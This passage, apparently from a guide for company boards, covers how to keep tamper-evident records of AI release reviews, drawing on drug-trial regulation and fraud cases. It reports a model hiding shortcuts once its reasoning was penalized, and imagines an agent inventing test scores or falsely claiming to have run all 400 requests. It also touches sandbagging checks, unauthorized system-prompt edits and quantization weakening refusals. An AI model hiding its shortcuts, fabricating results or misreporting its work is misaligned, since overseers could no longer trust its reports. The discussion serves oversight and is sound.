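In the correction on 18 May, two days before the vote, the test lead changed the name of the model she had tested. The original name was probably a typing error, since the two numbers differ only in the order of their digits, but somebody who had tested the wrong snapshot might make the same change. The reviewer should check which snapshot is listed in the run log. This check is possible because Brandt's reason for the change refers to the log, which she did not write.

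Moreau's late entry can prove some things. If the filter's log shows a check on 1 June, it supports his story. If the log shows that the filter screened every file on the list of training jobs, the condition was in force from the start. But the company still launched without the proof in its file, which it should not have done, and the index should keep showing that the proof arrived 24 days late.

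### Tickets, chats and phone calls

The testing program can write most of an evaluation log without help, including the snapshot, the settings, each request and answer, and the score. But if a tester overrules an automatic score, the log should keep both scores and the tester's reason, because six changed scores could turn M's result from a fail into a pass.

Many companies track reviews in tickets, which are entries in a shared task system, each with a status such as "open" or "approved". Ticket systems usually keep a history, so they already meet many of the requirements, but the accounts are often their weak point. If an automated account called "release-bot" closes a ticket, the log should also name the person whose action triggered it. Under the draft Annex 11, sharing an account violates data integrity unless the account is read-only.

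An approval also needs a clear meaning. The draft would have systems ask signers, where applicable, whether they are signing as a reviewer or an approver. This would help in chat, where a thumbs-up under "OK to launch Tuesday?" can mean "I approve" or just "I've seen this". EMA expects an electronic signature to identify the signer reliably, record the time, and become visibly invalid if anyone changes the document afterwards, and an emoji normally does none of these things. People can still discuss a release in chat, but the approval should be a signature on the decision record, with the thread attached.

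The drug rules give only partial guidance on chat. FDA says that Part 11 does not address email or text messages, but that companies should consider whether the method is secure enough for the information. EMA lists emails among the documents that can hold original trial data. An AI company that copied only Part 11 might have a complete log of its ticket system but no record of the conversation in which someone made the decision.

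Spoken approvals need a note on the same day. It should name the speaker, the listener, the release and any conditions, and the listener should send it to the speaker for confirmation. Without a reply, the note is evidence only of what the listener understood. Under AS 1215, an auditor's oral explanation can clarify written evidence but does not, by itself, show that the auditor did the work.

Murati's conversation with Altman about the Deployment Safety Board is a good example. A two-line email to Altman and Kwon, such as "Sam tells me Legal has decided this model can skip the DSB. Jason, is that right?", would have produced a dated answer from the person who supposedly gave the advice. It might also have prevented some of the conflicting testimony a jury heard three years later.

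### Records written by AI systems

AI systems now do a good deal of this work. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) can run M's test, score the answers and draft the analysis. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. They warn that the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify this oversight.

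The log should name the agent as the author of such a record. EMA's definition of "attributable" allows this, since it covers data from a person or a system. The label "AI-generated" is too vague, so the entry should identify the agent's snapshot, the instructions it received, the account it used and the person who started it. If the company later discovers that one version of the agent scores answers too leniently, it can find every file that relied on that version.

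A person still has to vouch for the record. Part 11 requires written policies that hold individuals accountable for what they do under their electronic signatures, and a company can't discipline a model or call it to testify. The signer should also have checked the record carefully enough to vouch for it. EMA objects to doctors signing data in batches because it defeats the purpose of a timely and thorough review. The same objection applies to an employee who signs forty AI-written analyses in ten minutes.

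She doesn't need to redo everything. Suppose the agent invented 20 of the 400 scores in M's test. If she picks 50 answers at random and scores them herself, she has about a 94 percent chance of including at least one of the invented scores, though she also has to recognize it as wrong. If the agent invented only one, her chance of including it falls to 12.5 percent, so this method is better at detecting widespread carelessness than a single false score.

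The agent's own description of its work isn't enough, because a model can leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The penalty made the reasoning a worse guide to what the model did. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but this did not mean that it took fewer, and the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

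Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The example comes from one training run and concerns reasoning rather than formal records, but a company should be just as careful about how it trains the agents that write its records. If an agent gets a lower score whenever it reports a skipped test, it may learn to stop reporting skipped tests.

The company needs a separate system log, written by software that the agent can't control. Suppose the agent sends M only 200 of the 400 requests, copies the results to fill in the rest, and reports that it "completed all 400". The log on the server that runs M would show 200 requests. The agent's account should have no permission to edit that log, just as a factory worker shouldn't administer the audit trail of her own machine. If another AI system reads the logs, a person should check a sample of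 its findings.

Drug regulators have not fully worked out how to treat AI either. EMA's 2023 guideline applies its general requirements to AI and leaves anything more specific to a possible future annex. The manufacturing rules are getting a new Annex 22 on AI. Paris reports that many companies objected to outright bans on particular technologies, such as large language models, and wanted the rules to depend on how critical the task is and what controls are in place.

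### Do people write less when lawyers may read it?

A dated, signed record of who knew what also helps anyone who later sues the company. Employees know this, and some will write less because of it. The best-known evidence comes from Google. The New York Times reported in *How Google Spent 15 Years Creating a Culture of Concealment* (2024) that executives facing antitrust scrutiny sent a memo in 2008 telling employees to think twice before writing about sensitive subjects. Google also changed its internal chat so that messages were not saved by default.

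In 2023, in a case that the games company Epic brought against Google, Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve chats it had a duty to keep. Many had disappeared after 24 hours because employees had left the history setting off. He let the jurors infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case, and they found for Epic. In the government's case over internet search, Judge Amit Mehta imposed no penalty for the deletions but warned Google that it might be penalized in a future case.

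Missing records therefore carry a legal risk of their own. Under US federal rules, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic messages, and a court can impose severe penalties if the company deleted them on purpose. The risk is far from certain, though, because a manager who never writes anything down has nothing to delete, and courts can do much less about that.

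Some companies try to solve the problem with legal privilege, which keeps communications between a client and a lawyer out of court if their purpose is legal advice. Employees may copy a lawyer on an awkward email or label a report "privileged". But the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers, not the underlying facts. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though a law firm had directed the work, because the bank would have needed a very similar report anyway for business reasons.

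Most safety reviews would probably be treated the same way, because the company's own policy requires them whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. Lawyers can still give confidential advice on a release, such as whether a state law applies to it. The company should keep that advice in a separate document and enter its date, author and subject in the index. Directors can normally read the company's legal advice, so privilege is a poor reason for a manager to withhold it from them.

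Drug regulation partly addresses the fear of writing candidly. FDA inspectors can demand a trial's records, but they generally do not read the reports of a company's internal quality audits, because the agency wants those audits to be frank. An AI regulator could adopt the same practice. That would not stop private plaintiffs from demanding the reports, so a safety researcher who fears a lawsuit more than an inspection would have little reason to write more freely.

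Records can also protect the people who make them. Where a law excuses honest mistakes, as California's does, a signed explanation from the day of the decision is much better evidence of good faith than testimony given three years later. If a customer defeated the filter in the way M described, her dissent would be awkward for the company, but the same file would show that the other four members knew about the danger and limited access because of it.

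Companies can get this benefit and still let ordinary chats expire on a fixed schedule, as long as they exempt the channels where people discuss releases and suspend deletions when a lawsuit looks likely. An individual employee should not be able to choose disappearing messages for a conversation about whether to launch.

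## Showing that records are unaltered and that the reviewed model is the one deployed

Model M's company can stop its testers and executives from editing the log, but it still needs an administrator to move the data to a new server and restore it after a crash. Anyone who can do that can usually also change "20 May" to "17 May" without leaving a trace. A second copy held by internal audit helps, but if the copies differ, a director has to decide which to believe. Cryptography is a cheap way to let other people detect that an administrator has rewritten the log, though it can't prevent the rewriting.

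### From a hash to a chain

The hashes in the index of M's file help show that the records are unaltered. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters for any file, from a two-line email to the weights of a large model, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. So if the secretary gives a director the hash of M's decision on 20 May, the company can't later pass off an edited decision as the original.

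Hash functions can become insecure over time. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) notes that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995 and that researchers broke it in 2017. A company that keeps files for ten years or more should expect to rehash them with a newer function.

An honest correction changes a record's hash just as fraud does, so a company should keep the old version and the reason for the change along with the hash. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and six days later the company corrected one phrase about a token limit. The corrected version would not match a hash of the first, but the dated changelog at the front explains the mismatch.

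Separate hashes don't show when someone has deleted a record along with its hash. A hash chain deals with this by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry before hashing it.

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so here is a toy version. Write each date as a number, such as 520 for 20 May. Multiply the previous entry's fingerprint by 7, add the date number, and keep the last three digits. (A real hash would cover every character of the entry, and would be far harder to forge.)

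| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test plan, 6 May | 7 × 0 + 506 = 506 | 506 |
| 2. Results, 13 May | 7 × 506 + 513 = 4,055 | 055 |
| 3. Approval, 20 May | 7 × 55 + 520 = 905 | 905 |
| 4. Proof of customer cap, 1 June | 7 × 905 + 601 = 6,936 | 936 |

Suppose one customer got access on 18 May, two days before the vote, and an administrator tries to hide this by changing the approval date to 17 May. Anyone who recalculates entry 3 now gets 7 × 55 + 517 = 902, but the log has 905.

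So he changes 905 to 902. Now entry 4 is wrong, because 7 × 902 + 601 = 6,915, which gives 915, and the log has 936. He changes 936 to 915. The log is now consistent, and nobody who has only the log can tell that he changed it. But a director who wrote down "936" on 1 June will see that something before that date has changed.

A hash chain gives little protection by itself, since a computer can recalculate the hashes for a million entries in seconds. It is useful because the company only has to put the latest hash where its administrators can't reach it, instead of protecting the whole log from them.

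### Leaving the latest hash with an outsider

The outsider can be an audit firm, a law firm or an independent director with her own email account. A program can send the outsider the latest hash every evening. The outsider doesn't need to see or understand the log, and can't learn anything about M from the hash's 64 characters. An administrator can still alter an entry before the next hash goes out, so the program should also send one immediately after each release decision.

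A company can also use a time-stamping authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), published as RFC 3161, standardized this service. The company sends the authority only a hash of the document, so the authority never sees the document itself. The authority adds a unique serial number and the time from a trustworthy source, signs the result and sends it back. Anyone can later use this signed token to confirm that the document existed before that time.

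A timestamp alone doesn't show what else the company had stamped, because the authority doesn't check who is asking and keeps no list of each company's requests. On 6 May, M's test lead could have had three plans stamped, with limits of 8, 12 and 20 failures. After the results came in, she could show whichever plan M had passed, with a genuine timestamp from before the test. If she had to enter each plan in a hash chain, all three would be in the log. It is therefore better to timestamp the latest hash of the whole log than individual documents.

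### Checking one entry among a million

A reader needs every entry to check a chain, which is a problem when the log has a million entries and some contain dangerous requests. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in the 1970s, solves this by hashing entries in pairs.

For the same four entries, the log hashes each one, then hashes 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and finally hashes those two results together to get a single top hash. To prove that the approval, entry 3, is in the log, the company gives the director that entry, the hash of entry 4, and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. She can check the proof without reading the other entries. She hashes the approval, combines it with the hash of entry 4, combines the result with the joint hash, and compares the final hash with the top hash on deposit.

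The proof for four entries contains two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds only one more. A million entries need about 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. With SHA-256 that comes to 640 bytes. (The log should add a random number to each entry. Otherwise someone could guess a short entry such as "approved 4–1" by hashing likely wordings.)

A similar proof shows that this month's log begins with last month's entire log, so nobody has removed or changed those entries since. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* gives an example in which a log grows from 7 entries to 13 and the proof takes six hashes.

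A dishonest company could still keep two logs, showing one to the directors and the other to a regulator, and each log would pass every check on its own. But the company would have to maintain both versions forever, and the directors and the regulator would discover the deception as soon as they compared their top hashes. If the company signs each top hash, it can't easily deny having issued both.

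Web browsers already depend on logs like this. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser relies on a certificate that links the site to a cryptographic key. A careless or hacked issuer could give a fraudster a certificate for the bank's name. Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible by recording them in public logs from which nobody can secretly delete an entry. The log gives a signed timestamp as a receipt for each certificate. Anyone who has seen a receipt can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and failure to supply it is evidence that the log has misbehaved (Laurie, 2013, *Certificate Transparency*).

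A fraudulent certificate can go unnoticed for months, even in an unaltered log, if nobody checks the entries. Under Certificate Transparency, anyone can run a monitor, and website owners can subscribe to one that notifies them of new certificates for their domains. Owners can recognize a fraudulent certificate because they know which ones they requested. An AI company could similarly notify each reviewer whenever an approval in her name enters the log. M's dissenting reviewer would then learn the same day if someone had recorded her vote as a yes.

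### What an unbroken chain cannot show

These methods show that a record has not changed since a given time, but not that it was true or complete when someone wrote it. A chain preserves an incorrect score, and it does not contain any decision that nobody wrote down.

Timestamps make backfilling records harder, though not impossible. A backdated approval can still get a valid timestamp, but its date will be no earlier than the day the approval was written. A director should therefore ask for the earliest proof that a record existed.

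### Why a hash of the weights is not enough

To check whether customers got the model that the reviewers approved, a director might ask an engineer to compare the hash of the approved weights with the hash of the live ones. If the hashes differ, the company has changed the model, but the product may behave differently even when they match.

The hidden instructions, or system prompt, are the easiest part to change. In February 2025, users noticed that someone had told Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that a co-founder told users an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". A few months later, somebody got around xAI's review process and changed the prompt again. A hash of Grok's weights would not have revealed either change. Engadget's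 *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI then promised to publish its system prompts and add checks so that employees couldn't change them without a review.

Authorized changes can go wrong too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in the spring of 2026 to three changes in the software around the models. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for a long time, and a new line in the system prompt limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. None of these changes affected people who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. The changes harmed the quality of the work rather than its safety, but an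 engineer can just as easily edit a safety instruction in the same prompt.

Routing, which determines which server or model answers a request, can also change what users get. In August and early September 2025, bugs in Anthropic's routing, compilation and other infrastructure intermittently made Claude's answers worse, as InfoQ (2025) reported.

Quantization means storing each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of small models and storage formats. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A team that tested only text quality would probably have approved all nine.

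Compression can make a model more or less likely to comply with jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a compressed copy of one Llama model complied with 34.8 percent of these prompts, compared with 45.0 percent for the original, but also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. Compression made a Qwen model more compliant when Kaya forced its reply to begin with the first words of a helpful answer. With a different compression program, neither model changed significantly.

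*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes earlier research as mixed and cites a finding that larger models behave more consistently across methods. Kaya's and Kadadekar's largest models had about 4 and 7 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for M. Their results are still a good reason to test the compressed copy itself if customers will use it.

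### The release manifest

A release manifest is a list of everything the company controls that affects how a release behaves, with an exact version and, where possible, a hash for each item. M's might look like this:

| Part | Entry for fine-tuning on model M |
|---|---|
| Weights | Snapshot M-0412, its numerical precision, and the hash of every file |
| Tokenizer and configuration | Hashes of the files that cut text into pieces and set up the model |
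| System prompt | Full text, with its version number |
| Filters | The training-data filter and any filters on requests and answers, with their thresholds |
| Tools | None |
| Settings | Amount of reasoning, length limits, and how the system shortens long conversations |
| Routing | Each customer's requests go only to that customer's copy |
| Software and hardware | Exact versions of the training and serving programs, and types of chip |
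| Experiments | None running |
| Access | At most 50 verified customers |

The line for experiments is there because companies often try different settings on different users. Two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce the bug in Claude Code. A company can't hash the web, so for a search tool it should record the provider, the version and what the model is allowed to do with the tool.

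The company then hashes the manifest, and the review body cites that hash in its decision. Each test result also needs the hash of the manifest for the model version tested, because tests often use several versions. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for deliberate underperformance that sampled 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a "helpful-only" one. If each transcript had a manifest hash, a reader could pick out those from the model that shipped.

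Fine-tuning gives each customer's copy of M new weights, so no copy's hash will match that of M-0412. The company needs a further record for each copy, showing that it was made from M-0412 using the approved training program with the filter on.

### Signing the model and the software around it

A digital signature on a hash shows who vouched for the files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing a list of the hashes of all the files in a model. Whoever uses the model checks the signature and recalculates the hashes, ideally just before loading the files. After fine-tuning or quantization, the company signs the new version and links it to the old one, as it would need to do for M's customer copies.

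CoSAI wants models to be first signed as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that one team often trains a model and another deploys it. Their free software signs models of any size, and since March 2025 Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog.

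Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends giving the training program a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model and is tied to the identity of a person or an automated job. The signature then goes into a transparency log. Sigstore presents this as a guard against a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name. It works only if someone watches the log and knows which signatures to expect. A company that doesn't want to reveal when it finishes a model could run a private log and deposit the log's top hash outside the company.

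Each filter and serving program needs a build attestation, a signed statement of which source code went into the program, which system built it and what the build produced. An engineer can use it to confirm that the running filter came from the code the reviewers read. Google (2023) proposed using SLSA, a framework for such statements, for AI models too.

CoSAI would also let people sign claims about a model's properties, such as a test score. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since. It is not evidence that the score is right. If a claim is false, CoSAI's answer is to stop trusting whoever signed it.

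### Running the test in secure hardware

Secure hardware can provide better evidence that a score came from a particular test. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. The chip also signs a measurement of the software it loaded, a step called attestation.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety tests. The developer sends the encrypted model into the sealed area and the auditor sends the encrypted test, so neither has to show the other its secrets. After the test runs there, the chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data, and the system publishes the statement in a transparency log. When customers later use the model in another sealed area, they can check that it has the same hash.

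The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about 48 times the $0.12 price on a graphics chip without the protection. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which matches a comparison with ordinary processors without the sealed area.) For a model of that size, 400 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 30 hours instead of 17 minutes, but they would cost less than $12, which a company that can train a frontier model can easily afford.

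Schnabl and colleagues expected suitable graphics chips to bring the cost down to about five times that of normal use. More recent measurements of the protection itself are far lower:

| Source | Hardware and task | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Answering requests on Nvidia B200 chips, well configured | 1–3% of throughput |
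| The same | Answering requests, standard software set-up | 30–40% |
| The same | Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) | Answering requests with an 8-billion-weight Llama model | Under 7% |
| The same | Answering requests with a 70-billion-weight Llama model | Near zero |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they compared the same machine with the protection on and off. They did not measure how much time attestation adds at start-up or test whether the protection withstands an attack.

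The same hardware can prevent the wrong model from starting. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a server that compares the weights, tokenizer and configuration with hashes fixed in its attested software, and loads the model only if they match. If M's company built its servers this way, an engineer who tried to launch M-0421 instead of M-0412 would get an error. The check covers only the servers that have it, so the company still needs a list of everything that is running.

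The evidence also depends on the chip maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that it depends on how well the system works and whether the list of approved software is up to date. Researchers have found several ways to attack such chips. An attested result can also mislead, because M's company could try tests outside the sealed area until it found one that M passed, then run only that one inside. For a board, the cheaper methods should come first, so I would want a company to have a complete manifest and a hash on deposit before it spent anything on attestation.

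### Which changes reopen a review

Under a strict rule, any change to the manifest requires a new review. A lenient rule requires one only for new weights, or for changes that the product team expects to affect safety. The strict rule is easy to check by comparing hashes, but staff would soon ask for a blanket exemption for trivial edits. The lenient rule would have allowed both changes to Grok's prompt without a new review, and it lets the product team, which has a deadline to meet, decide which changes are likely to affect safety.

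A workable rule separates blocking a launch from reopening a review. Any change to the manifest's hash blocks the launch until the log contains a new approval, a passed test or a signed exemption. The reviewers decide in advance which of these each kind of change needs:

| Change | Lenient rule | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Review | Review |
| Quantized copy of approved weights | Nothing | Full safety tests on the copy, and a review if the results worsen by more than a set margin |
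| Edit to the system prompt | Nothing | Automated safety tests, and a review if the edit removes a safety instruction |
| Weaker filter | Product team decides | Review |
| Stronger filter | Nothing | Launch at once, with tests within three working days |
| New tool | Product team decides | Review if the model can use it to act outside the conversation, otherwise tests |
| New chips, routing or serving software | Nothing | Automated safety tests |
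| More users than the approval allows | Product team decides | Review |

Anthropic has adopted something close to this for Claude Code. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and it promised to roll out gradually any change that might make the model less capable. Any such rule can still miss a problem if the tests are too narrow. The line about shorter answers had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests revealed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation.

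Frequent testing also produces false alarms. On the earlier assumptions, M would fail a repeat of its 400-request test about 15 percent of the time even if nothing had changed, so a team that makes 20 harmless changes a month would see about three failures. After any failure, the rule should require a larger test, say 2,000 new requests with a limit fixed in advance, so that staff can't just rerun the same test until it passes. The log should keep both results.

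Reviewers should compare rates of harmful answers rather than individual answers. Kaya stored three models at 8-bit precision, a change that barely affected them in other ways. The verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of the prompts, but the overall rate of harmful answers did not change significantly. An engineer who found one new harmful answer after a software update could therefore easily mistake noise for an effect of the update.

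The review body should also set an end date for each approval, perhaps six months away, and reopen the review earlier if a new attack gets past the safeguards. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance from model tests decays fastest, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. Checking the hash of M's manifest won't detect this decay, since the hash stays the same when someone publishes a method that defeats the data filter.

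## How drug inspectors found missing, late and invented records

A deposited hash can show that nobody has edited the record of M's approval since 20 May, but it can't show that five people voted that day. Drug inspectors often have the same problem. They may arrive years after a trial and have to work out whether the events in a complete-looking file happened.

### How often inspectors find defective files

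The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) inspects clinical trials in the UK. Andy Fisher, one of its senior inspectors, gave three years of figures for commercial sponsors in *Trial Master Files* (2016):

| Year | Sponsors inspected | Inspections with master-file findings | Grade of those findings | Inspections that needed extra days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 19 | 84% | 31% major | 10% |
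| 2013–14 | 22 | 82% | 78% major | 35% |
| 2014–15 | 11 | 82% | 22% critical, 67% major | 17% |

The share of inspections with findings hardly changed, but the findings became more serious. However, the numbers are small (22 percent in 2014–15 probably means two findings), and MHRA had amended its definition of "critical" by then. Under the amended definition, a finding is critical if inspectors can't readily access the file, or if the file is so incomplete that it "cannot form the basis of inspection" and obstructs their work.

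A company can therefore get the worst grade without having lied. FDAnews reported a critical finding from 2016–17 against a firm that kept essential documents in several electronic systems. The firm had not defined these systems as part of its master file, and inspectors had no access to them. Fisher mentions another sponsor that identified more than 40 systems relevant to its file. An AI company that spreads its reviews over tickets, chats, dashboards and test servers could easily have the same problem.

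MHRA's later statistics cover all of a sponsor's trial work, so they aren't comparable with Fisher's. MHRA's *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2023) shows that four of the seven commercial sponsors it inspected in the year to March 2020 had a critical finding. All four findings concerned the handling of side-effect reports, and each company had failed to fix problems from an earlier inspection. In the year before, four of eight had a critical finding, according to MHRA's *GCP INSPECTION METRICS 1st APRIL 2018– 31st MARCH 2019* (2021).

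Some details in the 2023 report are more useful to a board than the percentages. At one contract research organization (a company that sponsors hire to run trials), staff had repeated the main statistical analysis several times. The p-value, which indicates how surprising a result would be if the drug had no effect, changed across the runs. The staff couldn't explain why they had repeated the analysis and hadn't kept records that would have shown why.

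Staff at a university trials unit had to check whether they had failed to report any serious, unexpected side effects to the regulator. They found no unreported cases, but MHRA's inspectors then found three. Similarly, a board that asks a product team whether any past release skipped review may get a wrong answer even if the team is honest.

### What the published papers left out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rarely gives trial sites its worst inspection grade, "official action indicated". In fiscal 2013, it did so in about 2 percent of 644 inspections, or roughly 13. Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, investigated what happened to the research from sites that received this grade.

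Seife, who teaches journalism at New York University, collected documents on 421 of these inspections through freedom-of-information requests, web searches and FDA's published letters. The documents, dated between 1998 and 2013, mentioned about 600 trials, but FDA had blacked out so much that he could identify only 101. Researchers had published results from 68 of the 101, and he could tie specific violations to 57 of those.

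FDA found inadequate or inaccurate records in 35 of the 57 trials (61 percent). In 22 (39 percent), it cited researchers for falsification or submitting false information. Many trials had more than one kind of violation. Seife started from the worst inspections and could use only the documents that FDA had left readable, so these percentages don't measure how common such problems are in ordinary trials.

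Seife also found that the 57 trials led to 78 journal articles, only 3 of which mentioned the problems FDA had found. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, which left time to mention the problems. He found no later corrections or retractions that mentioned them either.

The omissions could matter a lot. In a large trial of the blood thinner apixaban, staff at a site in China had apparently altered patients' records. Without that site's data, the drug's effect on deaths was no longer statistically significant. In a trial of another blood thinner, rivaroxaban, 8 of the 16 sites that FDA inspected got the worst grade, and FDA judged the whole study unreliable. Its complaints included the "systemic discarding of medical records". The article that reported the trial's results mentioned neither the problems FDA found nor its judgment of the study.

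A director who reads only a model's public system card could be as badly informed as a doctor who read one of those 75 articles. If an auditor or regulator has examined the release, the director should ask for the examiner's own report.

### Cetero: technicians who were not in the building

Cetero Research analyzed blood samples for drug companies at a laboratory in Houston. Its records named the technician who prepared each set of samples and gave the time the work began. FDA (2010) compared these times with the building's electronic key-card log. Between April 2005 and June 2009, it found at least 1,900 instances, about 37 a month, in which the technician had arrived after the recorded start.

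A door log can miss a technician who follows a colleague in without using a card, but that could hardly explain 1,900 instances. Cetero itself accepted that some records were false. It said six chemists had misreported dates to get paid for weekend hours they hadn't worked, according to CenterWatch's *Cetero says FDA’s actions ‘difficult to understand’*. Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA says Cetero faked docs, manipulated samples at lab* (2011) reported FDA's reply that records were also false on weekdays, when nobody had a financial incentive to misreport dates. A director who receives an innocent explanation should check whether it accounts for all the odd records.

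FDA's lead investigator had visited Cetero's laboratory many times in the previous decade for routine inspections. According to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, he returned in May 2010 because a former employee had alleged that the company tampered with records and manipulated test data. Cetero says it reported the problem to FDA itself, and both accounts may be true.

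FDA also objected to test runs that staff made before the official ones. Laboratories can legitimately run a few samples first to let their instruments settle, but Cetero's staff followed no written procedure and kept no record confirming which samples they had used. The form that FDA (2010) issued after a second inspection in December shows that, in one study, staff made test runs before 35 of the 36 official runs, with 4 to 43 injections in each. FDA concluded that staff had apparently manipulated these samples to meet preset acceptance criteria, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA Notifies Pharmaceutical Companies that Studies Conducted by Cetero Research*.

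FDA did not treat all of Cetero's work alike. FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* divided it by date:

| When Cetero did the work | What sponsors had to do |
|---|---|
| April 2005 to February 2008 | Reanalyze the samples or repeat the study |
| March 2008 to August 2009 | Have an independent auditor check all of Cetero's work on the study, using the raw electronic data |
| September 2009 to 15 June 2010 | Nothing further |

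A board that discovers false approvals could do something similar, since repeating every past safety review will rarely be practical. Scientific American criticized the FDA for neither withdrawing the affected drugs nor naming them. A board should at least list the affected releases.

### GVK: one person's heartbeat in several files

In Hyderabad, India, GVK Biosciences ran bioequivalence trials, which test whether a generic drug delivers as much of its active ingredient to the body as the original does. GVK's files included electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that doctors use to monitor volunteers' health.

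In 2014, inspectors from the French medicines agency, ANSM, examined nine of the trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *EMA still wants 700 GVK-related drugs off the market*. They found that some ECGs did not belong to the people named on them. FDAnews' *700 Drugs Face Suspension in EU Over GVK Biosciences Flap* reports that GVK had submitted one person's results for several volunteers. Unlike the Cetero case, this one began with a routine inspection, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports.

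The people who handled the ECGs had also done other critical work in GVK's trials. By GVK's own account, quoted in domain-b's *EU regulators disapprove GVK Bio's clinical trials* (2014), this was why the European regulators had doubts. GVK argued in its defense that the ECGs had no direct bearing on whether the generics worked like the originals, and ANSM (2014) agreed that an ECG isn't needed to show bioequivalence.

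EMA's *GVK Biosciences* (2015) says that the manipulation appeared to have lasted at least five years and that the number of staff involved cast doubt on the site's trials generally. The agency recommended suspending around 700 forms and strengths of medicines. About 300 others stayed on the market because their makers had enough supporting data from elsewhere. The European Commission made the recommendation binding in July 2015.

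If M's accounts manager had filed one customer's identity check under five customers' names, the product team could truthfully reply that this had nothing to do with the 6 harmful answers out of 400. Directors should still ask what else the accounts manager recorded. They would be in a much better position, as the makers of those 300 products were, if an outside tester had also run the 400 requests.

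### Synapse: blood levels that overlapped

Synapse Labs, in Pune, India, also ran bioequivalence trials. Staff in these trials take blood from each volunteer repeatedly after a dose and plot how much of the drug it contains over time. People absorb and break down drugs at different speeds, so their curves should differ.

The Spanish medicines agency inspected Synapse remotely in 2020 and 2022. EMA's *Assessment report* (2024) lists five critical findings, four of them about how Synapse controlled its computer systems and data. The fifth concerned more than 20 studies from 2013 to 2018 in which the profiles of several pairs of volunteers overlapped. The inspectors received no acceptable explanation and considered the overlap consistent with somebody having copied one volunteer's profile to another.

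A single pair of similar curves would be weak evidence, because a study has many pairs. With 40 volunteers there are 780 of them:

40 × 39 / 2 = 780

If two random volunteers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking alike, a study of that size would have about a 54 percent chance of containing at least one such pair (treating the pairs as independent). Overlaps in more than 20 studies are harder to explain by chance.

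Some drug companies defended the data by pointing out that inspectors from several EU countries, the UK and the US had examined Synapse and found it compliant. The companies had also reanalyzed the data, partly with software that looks for similar curves, and found overlaps in only two studies. Some argued that volunteers of the same race, or from the same family, might process a drug similarly. EMA answered that this could not produce exactly the same drug levels in the blood over time, and that the earlier inspections might have missed serious violations.

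The agency recommended suspending most of the medicines that depended on Synapse's data because Synapse had failed to rule out deliberate misrepresentation, and because a quality system that had missed these problems might have missed others. The agency never claimed to have proved fraud. EMA's *Synapse* (2024) records that the Commission's binding decision followed on 24 May 2024. Synapse had tested more than 400 medicines for EU companies, according to *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*.

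### Records made for the inspector

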